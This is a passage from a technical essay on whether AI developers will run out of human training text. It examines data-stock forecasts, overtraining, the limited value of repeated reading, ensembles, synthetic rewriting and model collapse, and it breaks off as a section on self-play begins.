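An earlier forecast of when training text would run out has already failed. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They estimated the high-quality stock at about 10 trillion tokens, split roughly evenly between web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers. In 2024, Llama 3's training set was larger than that.

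Villalobos and colleagues attributed most of the difference to two discoveries when they revised the forecast. Researchers found that well-filtered web text could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate of usable text about fivefold. They also found that a model could read its text several times without much loss, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Better use of existing text moved the expected date four years later.

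This history is a reason to distrust the 2028 date too. But developers already filter the web and train repeatedly on the best parts, and the current estimate includes both techniques, so another postponement would need a different one.

Epoch AI's researchers always thought progress could continue after all the text had been used. In a 2022 poll, some of its staff gave about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that scaling could stagnate for that reason.

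### Private text and limits on access

People write far more than search engines can index. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and other content platforms hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and that messaging apps hold about the same amount. Adding both to a high estimate of the public web gives about 3 quadrillion. They estimated that this larger supply would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

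Developers are unlikely to get most of this text. Training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text also belongs to rival companies, so no single developer could collect all of it. Models would probably learn less from social media posts than from ordinary web pages.

Owners of public websites can also restrict access. The 300 trillion tokens include whatever Google has indexed and a filter would keep, whether or not the owner wants an AI company to use it. When publishers block the programs that collect training text, or win in court, the usable stock shrinks but the estimate stays the same. They would have to withdraw a large share of the web to make much difference, since losing half of it would make the text run out only about nine months sooner. Losing particular kinds of text could matter more, because the total counts a token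 from a medical journal the same as one from a shopping page.

Ten million people hired to type for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, or nearly 90 trillion tokens, which is close to the whole stock of distinct usable web text. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars, and Villalobos and colleagues doubted that this would be an economical way to get general training material. Images and videos don't remove the problem either. The researchers' rough conversion puts the web's images at about 300 trillion tokens and its videos at about 1,350 trillion, before any allowance for quality.

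### What developers train on now

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the size of the training sets behind their leading models, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The table lists the sizes developers reported for some of the largest training sets up to February 2026, with Llama 3.1 for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training tokens |
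|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | about 40 trillion |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | May 2025 | 36 trillion |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | July 2025 | 23 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | December 2025 | 25 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion, about half of it mixed text and images |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |

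These totals count every training token, including repeats, images and text generated by other models. NVIDIA, for instance, made about 2.5 trillion of Nemotron's tokens by using a model to rewrite or otherwise process web pages. The amount of distinct human text is therefore smaller than the totals in the table.

If the old trend had continued from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, the largest training set would have reached about 75 trillion by February 2026. None of the disclosed sets came close. Developers may already find good text hard to get, or they may have decided that selecting text more carefully helps more than adding to it. The figures fit either explanation, and the undisclosed sets could be larger. If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from Meta's 40 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion in mid-2027. If they grew at that rate from 30 trillion in early 2026,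 they would reach 300 trillion in the second half of 2028.

Developers also use more text than they need for a given level of ability, a practice researchers call overtraining. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, but a smaller model trained on more text costs less each time a customer uses it. Epoch AI lists about 214 tokens per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 248 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba trained its smallest Qwen 3 model on 60,000 tokens per parameter.

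The ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters are counted, because many recent models use only some of them for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, so it was trained on 15.5 tokens per parameter if all are counted and 484 if only the active ones are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of tokens to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models are trained on about 20 times as much text per active parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

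Overtraining brings a shortage closer. At the same training compute, a model with five times the usual ratio of text to parameters needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would use up the stock in 2027, and that overtraining by a factor of 100 would have used it up in 2025. The disclosed training sets show no sign of 100-fold overtraining.

But developers who overtrain their models can still scale up without more text. A company that overtrains 20-fold can build a model with 20 times as many parameters on the same text and still give it the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. Training it would use 20 times as much compute, equal to about two years of growth in training compute at the recent rate. However, the larger model would cost more to run for customers.

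### How fast text and compute grow

Kim and colleagues cite annual growth rates of 3% for web text and fourfold for pretraining compute. At those rates, five years would bring 16% more text and about 1,000 times more compute, which under the Chinchilla rule would require 32 times as much text.

The growth rate of text is uncertain. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as people create new ones. The number of internet users grows by 2 to 4% a year, and Villalobos and colleagues chose a range of 0 to 10% a year for the growth of text. The exact rate hardly matters, because even if text grew by 20% a year instead of 10% for a decade, the extra text would cover only about one more year of growth in training sets.

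The growth of compute matters much more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in pretraining compute slowed to that rate, the recommended amount of text would take five years to grow tenfold, compared with 3.3 years at fourfold annual growth. A company that can't afford enough chips to keep up the faster rate would therefore take longer to run short of text.

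### What repeated reading is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) produced the first widely used formula for the value of repeated text, and Epoch AI's stock estimate relies on their work. As Lovelace and colleagues describe it, the formula replaces the amount of text with an effective amount:

effective text = U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a constant that determines how soon repeats lose their value. The first few extra passes count almost as much as new text. As R grows, the exponential term shrinks toward zero and effective text approaches U(1 + R*). Muennighoff and colleagues put this limit at between 3 and 15 times the distinct text. If the limit is 15 times, four passes are equivalent to 3.7 times the distinct text and 16 passes to about 10 times.

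According to this formula, repeats can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that reads the same text too often memorises its details and gets worse at predicting anything else, which researchers call overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues measured the damage in hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and up to 16 passes. Each extra pass did more harm than the one before, and large models with little text suffered most. In the simplest version of their scaling law, repeated tokens count as fully new, but the loss also rises by a penalty:

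penalty = P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters and P is a constant that depends on the training method. Doubling the size of the model doubles the penalty for each extra pass.

Lovelace and colleagues also explained why Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended small models and many passes in their 2023 paper. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken the basic scaling law from other researchers' experiments, and it accounted for only 71% of the variation in their own single-pass runs. A version fitted to those runs accounted for 99%, and under that version the same data supported larger models and fewer passes.

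In a direct test with 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the older formula gave an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data, while the new one gave 2.2 billion and three passes. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better.

Overfitting also depends on weight decay, the penalty on large parameter values that Kim and colleagues strengthened. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay to ten times its usual value, the penalty constant P fell by about 70%. With 250 million tokens, roughly tripling the compute improved perplexity from 23.4 to 23.1 under the usual setting and from 22.9 to 20.3 under strong weight decay. A developer who tried only the usual setting would have seen what looked much like a data wall, even though the same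 text could support a much better model.

### Getting more from each token

In September 2025 experiments on 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. They then measured how much text the standard recipe would need to match each improvement. That recipe already allowed several passes over the same text, so the gains were beyond what repetition alone provided.

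For a hypothetical model of unlimited size, better weight decay alone helped as much as having 2.29 times as much text. Adding ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, raised the figure to 5.17. One theory of why ensembles help is that a single model tends to rely on one of several useful clues in the text, while separately trained models happen to pick up different ones.

The 5.17 figure is an extrapolation to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. They repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated a gain of more than fivefold for each amount of text. Their fitted curves predict that the gain will persist with more text, but 1.6 billion tokens is about one ten-thousandth of what Llama 3 was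 trained on.

Achieving these gains takes an enormous amount of compute. The Chinchilla rule would pair 200 million tokens with a model of 10 million parameters. Training five models of 1.4 billion parameters, each for at least eight passes over the text, takes over 5,000 times as much compute as training that small model. If more text had been available, a developer could have got the same benefit from 3.75 times as much text and a model sized to match, using about 14 times the small model's compute. Stretching text this way makes sense only for a developer with spare chips and no better use for them.

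A developer does not have to run the whole ensemble for every customer. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of the same size.

Ensembles also helped a model that had already finished pretraining. An ensemble of eight copies, trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on all 73 billion tokens with the published settings scored 39.2%. Part of the gain came from ordinary tuning, since smaller batches and repeated passes over the 4 billion tokens had already raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%.

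Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a smaller improvement that worked on top of strong weight decay. They trained each model on both the normal text and a copy with random tokens hidden, to keep it from relying too heavily on memorised details. This roughly doubled the computation per batch and, in experiments with 200 to 400 million tokens, helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

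Xu and colleagues also tested other researchers' finding that diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in any order, learn more from scarce text than models that read from left to right. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model did better, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for the left-to-right model. With strong weight decay for both, the left-to-right model was slightly ahead, at 3.42 against 3.48. The reported advantage had come mostly from poor tuning of the left-to-right models.

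Their most worrying result is that, in their experiments, cutting the training text from 400 million tokens to 100 million hurt larger models more than smaller ones. The standard scaling law predicts equal harm, because in that law the loss from too little text doesn't depend on model size. They proposed a law in which model size and text interact, and used runs on up to 300 million tokens to predict the results at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the standard law. If the same holds for frontier models, building ever larger models on a fixed stock of text will improve performance less than the standard law predicts.

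### A ceiling on repeated text

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, estimated how much a developer could gain from unlimited extra reading. They start with D distinct tokens and let the model read a further D′ tokens derived from them, either by repeating the text or by rewriting it. Each derived token is worth a fraction η of a new one, so the effective amount of text is D + ηD′. If r = D′/D is the number of extra passes, their fitted formula is

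η = (R*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R*))

Since D′ = rD, the effective amount equals D(1 + ηr). Multiplying the formula by r gives

ηr = R*(1 − e^(−r/R*))

As r grows, the exponential vanishes, ηr approaches R* and effective text approaches D(1 + R*). More passes can never take it beyond that.

Muennighoff and colleagues had treated R* as a constant. Qin and colleagues let it vary with the amount of text and the number of parameters N:

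R* = K(D/N)^ρ N^σ

For repeated reading, they found a natural logarithm of K of 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. A model with 3 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter then has

ln R* = 10.93 − 0.42 ln 20 − 0.41 ln(3 × 10^9) = 10.93 − 1.26 − 8.95 = 0.72

so R* is about 2.1. However often the model reads its 60 billion tokens, they can be worth at most 3.1 times as much as a single reading. The table applies the same calculation to other sizes.

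| Parameters | Distinct text at 20 tokens per parameter | R* | Most the text can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 4.0 | 5.0 times one reading |
| 3 billion | 60 billion tokens | 2.1 | 3.1 times |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 0.49 | 1.5 times |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion tokens | 0.19 | 1.2 times |
| 5 trillion | 100 trillion tokens | 0.10 | 1.1 times |

Collecting the powers of D and N gives R* = K × D^(−0.42) × N^(0.01), so the ceiling falls as the body of text grows, while the size of the model makes almost no difference for a fixed body of text. By this formula, large models seem to gain less from repetition because they are trained on more text. A plausible reason is that trillions of tokens already contain most common patterns many times, so a second reading adds less.

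The last row affects when the shortage would begin. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens counts about 100 trillion distinct tokens roughly three times. With R* at 0.10, repetition would make those tokens worth only about 110 trillion distinct ones, and training sets growing 2.4-fold a year would reach that limit about 14 months before they reached 300 trillion.

This is a very long extrapolation. Qin and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and at most 30 billion distinct tokens, so a trillion-parameter model is about 1,700 times the size of the largest of them. Their 95% interval for σ runs from −0.55 to −0.35. Changing σ alone to −0.35 would raise R* for the trillion-parameter model from 0.19 to 1.0. That overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because they fitted the constants together and a change in one would partly offset a change in another,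 but the second decimal place of the 0.19 estimate still means little.

They did test the formula on larger models, fitting it only to runs with 14 million and 30 million parameters and then predicting the losses of models with up to 600 million. The typical error was about 8%, which, at the losses Kim and colleagues measured, is as large as the whole gain from adding ensembles to strong weight decay. The general pattern that R* varies has better support, because predictions for runs left out of the fit were about 40% worse with a constant R*.

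The ceiling applies to repeated and rewritten text. Qin and colleagues did not test ensembles, so their result is compatible with the fivefold gain of Kim and colleagues, who compared ways of learning from text a model had already been trained on several times. Repetition could lose nearly all its value at the frontier while ensembles remained valuable.

### Hard stop or slope

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 15 trillion parameters on text worth 300 trillion tokens, then uses all further compute to train larger models on the same text. The table uses the corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues to compare the resulting improvement with the improvement the same compute would have brought if the amount of text had grown too.

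| Increase in compute after text runs out | Improvement, as a share of that with enough text |
|---|---|
| First tenfold increase | 89% |
| Second | 60% |
| Third | 41% |
| Fourth | 28% |

At fourfold annual growth, each tenfold increase takes about 1.7 years. Progress from pretraining would hardly slow in the first of these periods, and would take more than three years to fall below half its normal rate. On these figures, the data wall would be a gradual slowdown. The interaction that Xu and colleagues found would make the slowdown sharper, and a lower ceiling on repetition would make it start sooner. Techniques that get more from the same text would have the opposite effect. The recommended amount of text doubles every year at this rate of growth, so the 3.75-fold gain from a real ensemble would delay the slowdown by nearly two years if it held at full scale and the company could afford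 the extra computation.

Something closer to a hard stop is possible if developers do not adapt, as the runs with ordinary weight decay show. But companies that spend billions on chips have a strong reason to try a different setting. They would also notice the gains shrinking and have years to look for other training material while their larger models still improved.

If training runs start using all the available text in 2028 and compute keeps quadrupling, the rate of improvement would fall below half its normal level in about 2031. By then a single training run would need 5 × 10^30 FLOP, about 100,000 times as much as GPT-4, and companies may run out of money before they reach that scale.

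## Whether model-written text can replace human text

Models can already produce trillions of tokens at little cost, so a company that runs short of human text can easily get model-written text. Its value as a replacement depends on whether another model learns as much from it as it would from new human writing.

### How models produce training text

In the most widely used method, rewriting, a developer gives a model a web page and asks for the same content in another form, such as an encyclopaedia article or a set of questions and answers. In an example from Tramel, the statement that solar power contributed nearly one-fifth of California's electricity in 2019 is reworded as the statement that it supplied close to 20%. The developer does this for millions of pages, filters out obvious failures and mixes the results with the originals.

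For its Phi models, Microsoft had a model write textbook chapters on given topics, with explanations, examples and exercises, rather than restate existing pages. Phi-1, released in 2023, trained on about 7 billion tokens of such material and solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, rivalling models ten times its size. For Phi-4, in 2024, Microsoft used about 400 billion synthetic tokens, roughly 40% of the training text. Tramel doubts that the approach can reach the trillions of tokens that leading models need, because someone has to list the topics and there is no end to what a model should know.

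In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an undated essay, describes how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make its R1 model good at reasoning, then gave much smaller models the same skill by training them on R1's worked answers. Distillation is a cheap way to catch up, but the company with the best model has nothing better to copy. According to *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), text from a stronger model can be up to seven times as effective as real text, but the student's improvement soon levels off near the teacher's ability. The undated essay also says, without giving a source, that AI companies train very large models that they never release and use them to write training text for smaller ones. This practice would not help the largest model itself.

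Yang and colleagues generate synthetic text without using a stronger model. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so a model can miss what related documents, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it, have in common. Yang and colleagues first search the training set for pairs of similar documents. They then take a model already trained on the individual documents and train it to predict the second document of each pair from the first. They use this model to write new documents related to the existing ones, then train a model on the old and new documents together.

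They tested this with a model of 3 billion parameters, at most 50 billion distinct tokens of human text and a training run of a trillion tokens. The model did better than one trained on the originals 20 times over, and it closed a significant part of the gap to a model trained on 20 times as much distinct text. The comparison may overstate the method's benefit, since 20 passes can cause heavy overfitting unless the developer also raises weight decay, as Kim and colleagues did.

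Microsoft Research's *SynthLLM* also draws on several documents at once, extracting the main concepts from web pages on a subject and combining concepts from different pages. Open models then write questions about the combinations and answer them. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) reports that when Microsoft Research tested the system in mathematics, the gains levelled off at about 300 billion tokens. That is about 0.3% of the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable web text.

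### Where new information could come from

A model trained only on a set of documents has no source for facts about the world that those documents neither contain nor imply, because everything it writes depends on the documents, the training procedure and random numbers. Having a model rewrite those documents therefore can't supply the unrecorded expertise that Tom Reed said AI research depends on.

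Model-written text can still help, because a model learns much less from a text than the text contains. Someone who has just read the rules of chess doesn't know which positions are won, even though the rules determine this. Similarly, training text implies many facts that a model doesn't learn from a single pass. Tramel cites an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on documents presented in many forms, including timelines and memory aids, and then matched Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at recalling rare facts. In another experiment, by the developer of Kimi K2, training once on each of ten different rewrites worked at least as well as training ten times on one rewrite.

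New information can also enter from outside the documents. A rewriter trained on other material can pass on what it learned there. Software tests, proof checkers and people also add information by picking out good answers. The essay on the data frontier warns that a model without such help tends to repeat itself. When its author asked Claude for short stories about a historic event, three out of four were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Giving the model a Wikipedia article to work from makes the output more varied and accurate. The essay doubts that generated text can fill the gaps in science as it has in mathematics, because papers record only the end of the research process.

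Evidence suggests that much of the benefit of rewriting training text comes from its new form rather than the rewriter's knowledge, because larger rewriters don't always produce better training text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared rewrites by three sizes of Llama 3. Rewrites by the 8-billion-parameter version were more useful than those by the 3-billion version, but the 70-billion version did no better than the 8-billion one, and did worse for encyclopaedia-style text. Tramel reports similar results from DatologyAI, where the model with the lowest test scores of those compared produced the best training text. However, Kang and colleagues judged the rewrites by training a model with only a billion parameters on 5 billion tokens, and a model that small may not be able to learn the extra knowledge in a stronger rewriter's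 text.

### Why training on copies of copies fails

The best-known warning about training on model-written text is a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues. They trained successive generations of models on the output of earlier ones and found that rare content disappeared and the outputs grew more alike, an effect called model collapse.

The main cause is sampling. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every million documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. In that case, the successor has no example to learn from, and the phrase is permanently lost. Each generation loses a few more rare phrases this way, while common ones survive.

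Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that this happens because each generation's text replaces the last. As Tramel summarises their result, mixing in real data prevents the collapse. A small calculation shows why. Suppose each generation of models learns the average length of a sentence from the same number of documents, and the sampling error in one such estimate has variance v. If every generation sees only its predecessor's text, the errors add up, and after k generations the variance is kv. If developers keep all the earlier text, including the human text, the newest documents are only 1/k of the total and shift the average only 1/k as far. The variance is then

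v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

which never exceeds 1.64v. After 100 generations the typical error is ten times its original size in the first case and about 1.3 times in the second.

Keeping the human text works less well against mistakes that every generation makes in the same direction. Suppose each model writes sentences one word longer, on average, than those it learned from. If each generation's text replaces the last, sentences are 100 words longer after 100 generations. If all the earlier text is kept, they are only about four words longer, but they never quite stop growing. Models that rewrite text do make systematic mistakes. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a page about engineered "predator" bacteria that release a chemical instead of eating their prey. The model's rewrite of that page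 includes the claim that the bacteria eat the prey.

Later work has narrowed the warning about collapse but hasn't settled it. Another 2024 study, by Dohmatob and colleagues, had found that collapse could begin with as little as 1% synthetic text. Kang and colleagues saw no such damage from rewritten text at any scale they tested, but textbook-style text caused losses much like those the theory predicts. They also trained only one generation of models on synthetic text, and collapse develops over many generations. Meanwhile, models are writing a growing share of the web. Roberts and colleagues discarded every page dated 2023 or later to limit model-written text in their human sample, but companies that need fresh text can't take that precaution.

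### Why mixtures work best

Kang and colleagues trained over a thousand models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web pages. When the training set was large, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as web pages alone. In a finer search, the best share of encyclopaedia-style rewrites was about 30% at every size. The best share of question-and-answer rewrites fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones.

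Models trained only on synthetic textbook-style text had notably higher loss than those trained on web pages. Training data that was one-third textbook-style text began to help after about 20 billion tokens, but a two-thirds share still did worse than web pages alone. In small runs, the best share was often below 5%.

Kang and colleagues could not fully explain why mixtures of web pages and synthetic text perform best. Synthetic text uses a slightly narrower vocabulary, but this does not seem to explain the result, because web pages alone matched the test documents most closely in word frequency and still did worse than the mixtures. The researchers suspect a trade-off between clean writing and variety. Their web pages were also unfiltered, which left a rewriting model plenty to clean up. A company that already filters its text carefully would probably gain less.

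### What a rewritten token costs

The fivefold to tenfold gain doesn't count the computation spent on rewriting. Roberts and colleagues include it in their budget:

total compute = 6ND + 4N_r·R·D

6ND is the compute usually needed to train the new model. R is the share of the new model's D training tokens that are rewrites, and N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter. For each rewritten token, the rewriter uses two operations per parameter to read the original and two more to write the new version.

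Kang and colleagues used a rewriter with 7 billion parameters, and many of their test models had 1 billion. At these sizes, if rewrites make up a third of the training tokens, each token takes about 2.6 times as much compute by the formula as training alone. This reduces a fivefold to tenfold gain to about twofold to fourfold. The developer can recover some of the lost gain by using the same rewrites for several models. For a model with a trillion parameters, the same rewriter would add less than 0.2% to the compute.

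Rewriting existing text with a model is cheap. Tramel estimates that using a 3-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA H100 chips costs $14 to $35 per billion tokens, or up to $35,000 per trillion. He expects the cost to fall about tenfold with each generation of chips. If rewriting every page on the web a hundred times could replace new human text, companies could easily pay for it.

### How rewriting scales when text is plentiful

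Roberts and colleagues wanted to predict the best share of rewrites for large training runs from small ones. They added two terms to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F

F is a version of the repetition penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, and it is zero when there is enough human text. E(R) takes the place of the constant E and depends on the share of rewrites:

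E(R) = E₀ − λ_n log(1 − (1 − ρ_n)R) − λ_s log(ρ_s + (1 − ρ_s)R)

The formula divides the test material into a part of size λ_n, which human training text covers better, and a part of size λ_s, which rewrites cover better. Each ρ measures how well one kind of text covers the part that the other covers better. Both fitted ρ values are close to zero, so the best share of rewrites is roughly the share of the test material that rewrites cover better, λ_s/(λ_n + λ_s). This is 32% for the fitted values λ_n = 0.0241 and λ_s = 0.0113, and it changes with the test.

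The researchers used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and rewrites of those pages by SmolLM2, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters. When they counted the compute used for rewriting, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22 FLOP. Most of the rise occurs because rewriting adds proportionally less compute to larger training runs. A 32% share of rewrites adds two-thirds to the training compute at 10^19 FLOP, where the best model has about 550 million parameters, but less than 2% at 10^22 FLOP.

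Roberts and colleagues then trained four 22-billion-parameter models on 76 billion tokens each. The loss at the predicted best share was within 1.1% of their forecast, which they had based on runs with at most a thirtieth of the compute. The table compares the four models with SmolLM2, before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Every column except the last shows loss in bits per byte, so lower is better. General text means Paloma, a collection of 16 kinds of writing.

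| Model | General text | Mathematics | Code | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 32% rewrites | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% rewrites | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| Rewrites only | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |
| SmolLM2, instruction-trained (the rewriter) | 0.972 | 0.697 | 0.426 | 60.6% |
| SmolLM2, original | 0.943 | 0.707 | 0.399 | 61.7% |

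The model trained on 32% rewrites had a lower loss than its rewriter on 10 of the 16 kinds of writing, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. Roberts and colleagues conclude that a rewriter's ability does not cap what models can learn from its text. This matters for the scenario because a company at the frontier has no stronger model to write its training text.

The details make this result less impressive. The model trained only on human text already beat the rewriter on six of the 16, and rewriting added four more. Instruction training had also made SmolLM2 worse at predicting ordinary text, and the version from before that training lost to the new model on only three. A third of the improvement in general text came from programming languages, which FineWeb-Edu barely covers and SmolLM2 was trained on extensively. On two collections of ordinary web pages, rewriting raised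 the loss slightly. The share of questions answered correctly hardly changed.

Rewriting also helps less when the human text is better. In small training runs on DCLM, a stronger collection of web pages, the best share of rewrites was only about 8%. Even without counting the compute used for rewriting, the estimated reduction in final loss was about a fourteenth of the reduction for FineWeb-Edu.

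### How rewriting works when text runs out

In a second experiment, closer to the scenario, Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of human text and used no strong rewriter. For each of four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size with one pass over that text. They then taught it to follow rewriting instructions using 7 million tokens of examples generated by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. These examples were outside help, but probably too few to add much knowledge. Each rewriter then produced many versions of the 5 billion tokens.

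The largest model began to overfit after three passes over human text alone, but adding rewrites let the researchers keep increasing compute. The best share of rewrites for that model rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest, which was enough compute for 24 passes over the human text. At that budget, the best run included fewer than five passes over the human text and about 58 billion tokens of rewrites. At every model size, the best mixture beat the best run on human text alone, even when the researchers stopped that run before it overfitted.

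The rewriting models did not write well, but they produced useful training text. Two other models judged the smallest one's versions better than SmolLM2's in only 28% of comparisons.

The advantage of rewriting over plain repetition may be smaller than it looks. Roberts and colleagues tuned their training settings on a small model trained on 2.5 billion tokens, then scaled them up by formula. Settings chosen for repetition might have let the models get more from the human text, as they did for Kim and colleagues. Rewriting took longer to help with some skills than others. On general knowledge questions, the largest model did best with human text alone until the training budget exceeded six passes.

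### The dispute over large models

Qin and colleagues were much more pessimistic, and projected that rewriting stops being useful for models with about 7 billion parameters. They fitted their formula for the most value that derived text can add to data on both rewrites and repeated reading, again using SmolLM2 as the rewriter. According to the formula, at 20 tokens per parameter, unlimited rewrites can add at most 18 times the value of the original text for a model with 50 million parameters, 0.7 times for one with 600 million, and 0.03 times for one with 7 billion.

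By the same formula, rewrites could add at most a tenth to the value of the human text for a model and training set the size of Roberts's 22-billion-parameter run. But Roberts and colleagues estimate that a model trained without rewrites would need five times as many human tokens to match their mixture, or twelve times by another fit to their data.

The two groups' results conflict partly because they tested different things. Roberts and colleagues had plenty of human text for their 22-billion-parameter run and replaced some of it with rewrites. Qin and colleagues tested how much rewrites could add to a fixed amount of human text. They also tested their models on held-out documents from the same collection as the training text, whereas Roberts and colleagues used 16 outside sources. The formula for E(R) predicts that rewrites make the final loss worse if the test documents are of the same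 kind as the human training text. Both groups could therefore be right if rewrites barely help a model predict similar web pages but do help with code or mathematics.

The experiment with 5 billion tokens is a fairer comparison, but it is also inconclusive. Qin's formula gives repetition a higher limit than rewriting for a 3-billion-parameter model with that much text. Roberts and colleagues got their best results by combining the two. Qin and colleagues did not try this, but they did tune weight decay, which makes repetition work better.

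Roberts and colleagues have shown that rewrites can help a model well above 7 billion parameters, but not that they can replace missing human text at that size. A direct test would train a model of 20 billion parameters or more on a limited set of well-filtered text, with settings tuned for repeating that text, and then add rewrites. Even that model would be far smaller than frontier models.

### What developers disclose

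Developers of open models have used synthetic text in pretraining for years. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC collection contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion (30%) are synthetic. According to Tramel, Alibaba used trillions of synthetic tokens for Qwen 3, and Moonshot AI rewrote documents for Kimi K2. Kang and colleagues mention that Meta trained Llama 4 on synthetic reasoning examples in a separate stage after the main one.

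OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish no comparable figures. Tramel says that companies build frontier models with synthetic pretraining, but he works for a company that sells the chips for it, and his examples come from open models. Because the technique is so cheap, the leading companies probably use it, but how much they gain from it is unknown.

### Whether rewriting could cause a jump

The gains from rewriting seem to have come gradually. Developers went from 7 billion synthetic tokens in 2023 to trillions by 2025, while they still had unused human text. Each version of the technique was useful before the next one appeared. People who expect gradual progress predicted this order, and it contradicts the claim that no moderately good substitute would appear before an excellent one.

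The size of the gain also points to gradual progress. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, a fivefold to tenfold saving in text covers about two years of growth, and developers have already achieved some of that saving. With 30% model-written text, the share that worked best in most tests, 100 trillion tokens of human text would support a training set of only about 143 trillion. A larger share helps mainly when a developer has far more compute than text, as in the experiment with 5 billion tokens. Companies could also anticipate the gain, since small runs predicted the result of a much larger one to within about 1%.

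A jump would be more likely if better models wrote much better training text. There is little sign of this for rewriting. A 70-billion-parameter rewriter was no better than an 8-billion-parameter one. Roberts and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on text from a 3-billion-parameter rewriter instead of a 1-billion-parameter one. At the best mixtures, the larger rewriter closed at most 22% of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model. Even their weakest rewriter was useful, so they did not find a minimum level of skill below which rewriting fails.

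Text that contains worked reasoning could have a different effect. Tramel reports that Akter and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, 20% of which were reasoning examples. After pretraining, the model scored 50% on programming tests, compared with 41% for a model trained without the examples. After reinforcement learning, the gap was wider on another programming test, at 32% against 13%. Better training text can therefore help more than the pretraining results suggest, because it also improves what a model learns during reinforcement learning.

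## Whether self-play works beyond board games

Self-play requires only tasks and a way to score the model's attempts, whereas a rewriting model needs existing documents. In board games, that has been enough to take models from random moves to superhuman play. Self-play would be the most powerful substitute for human text if it worked as well in other fields.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

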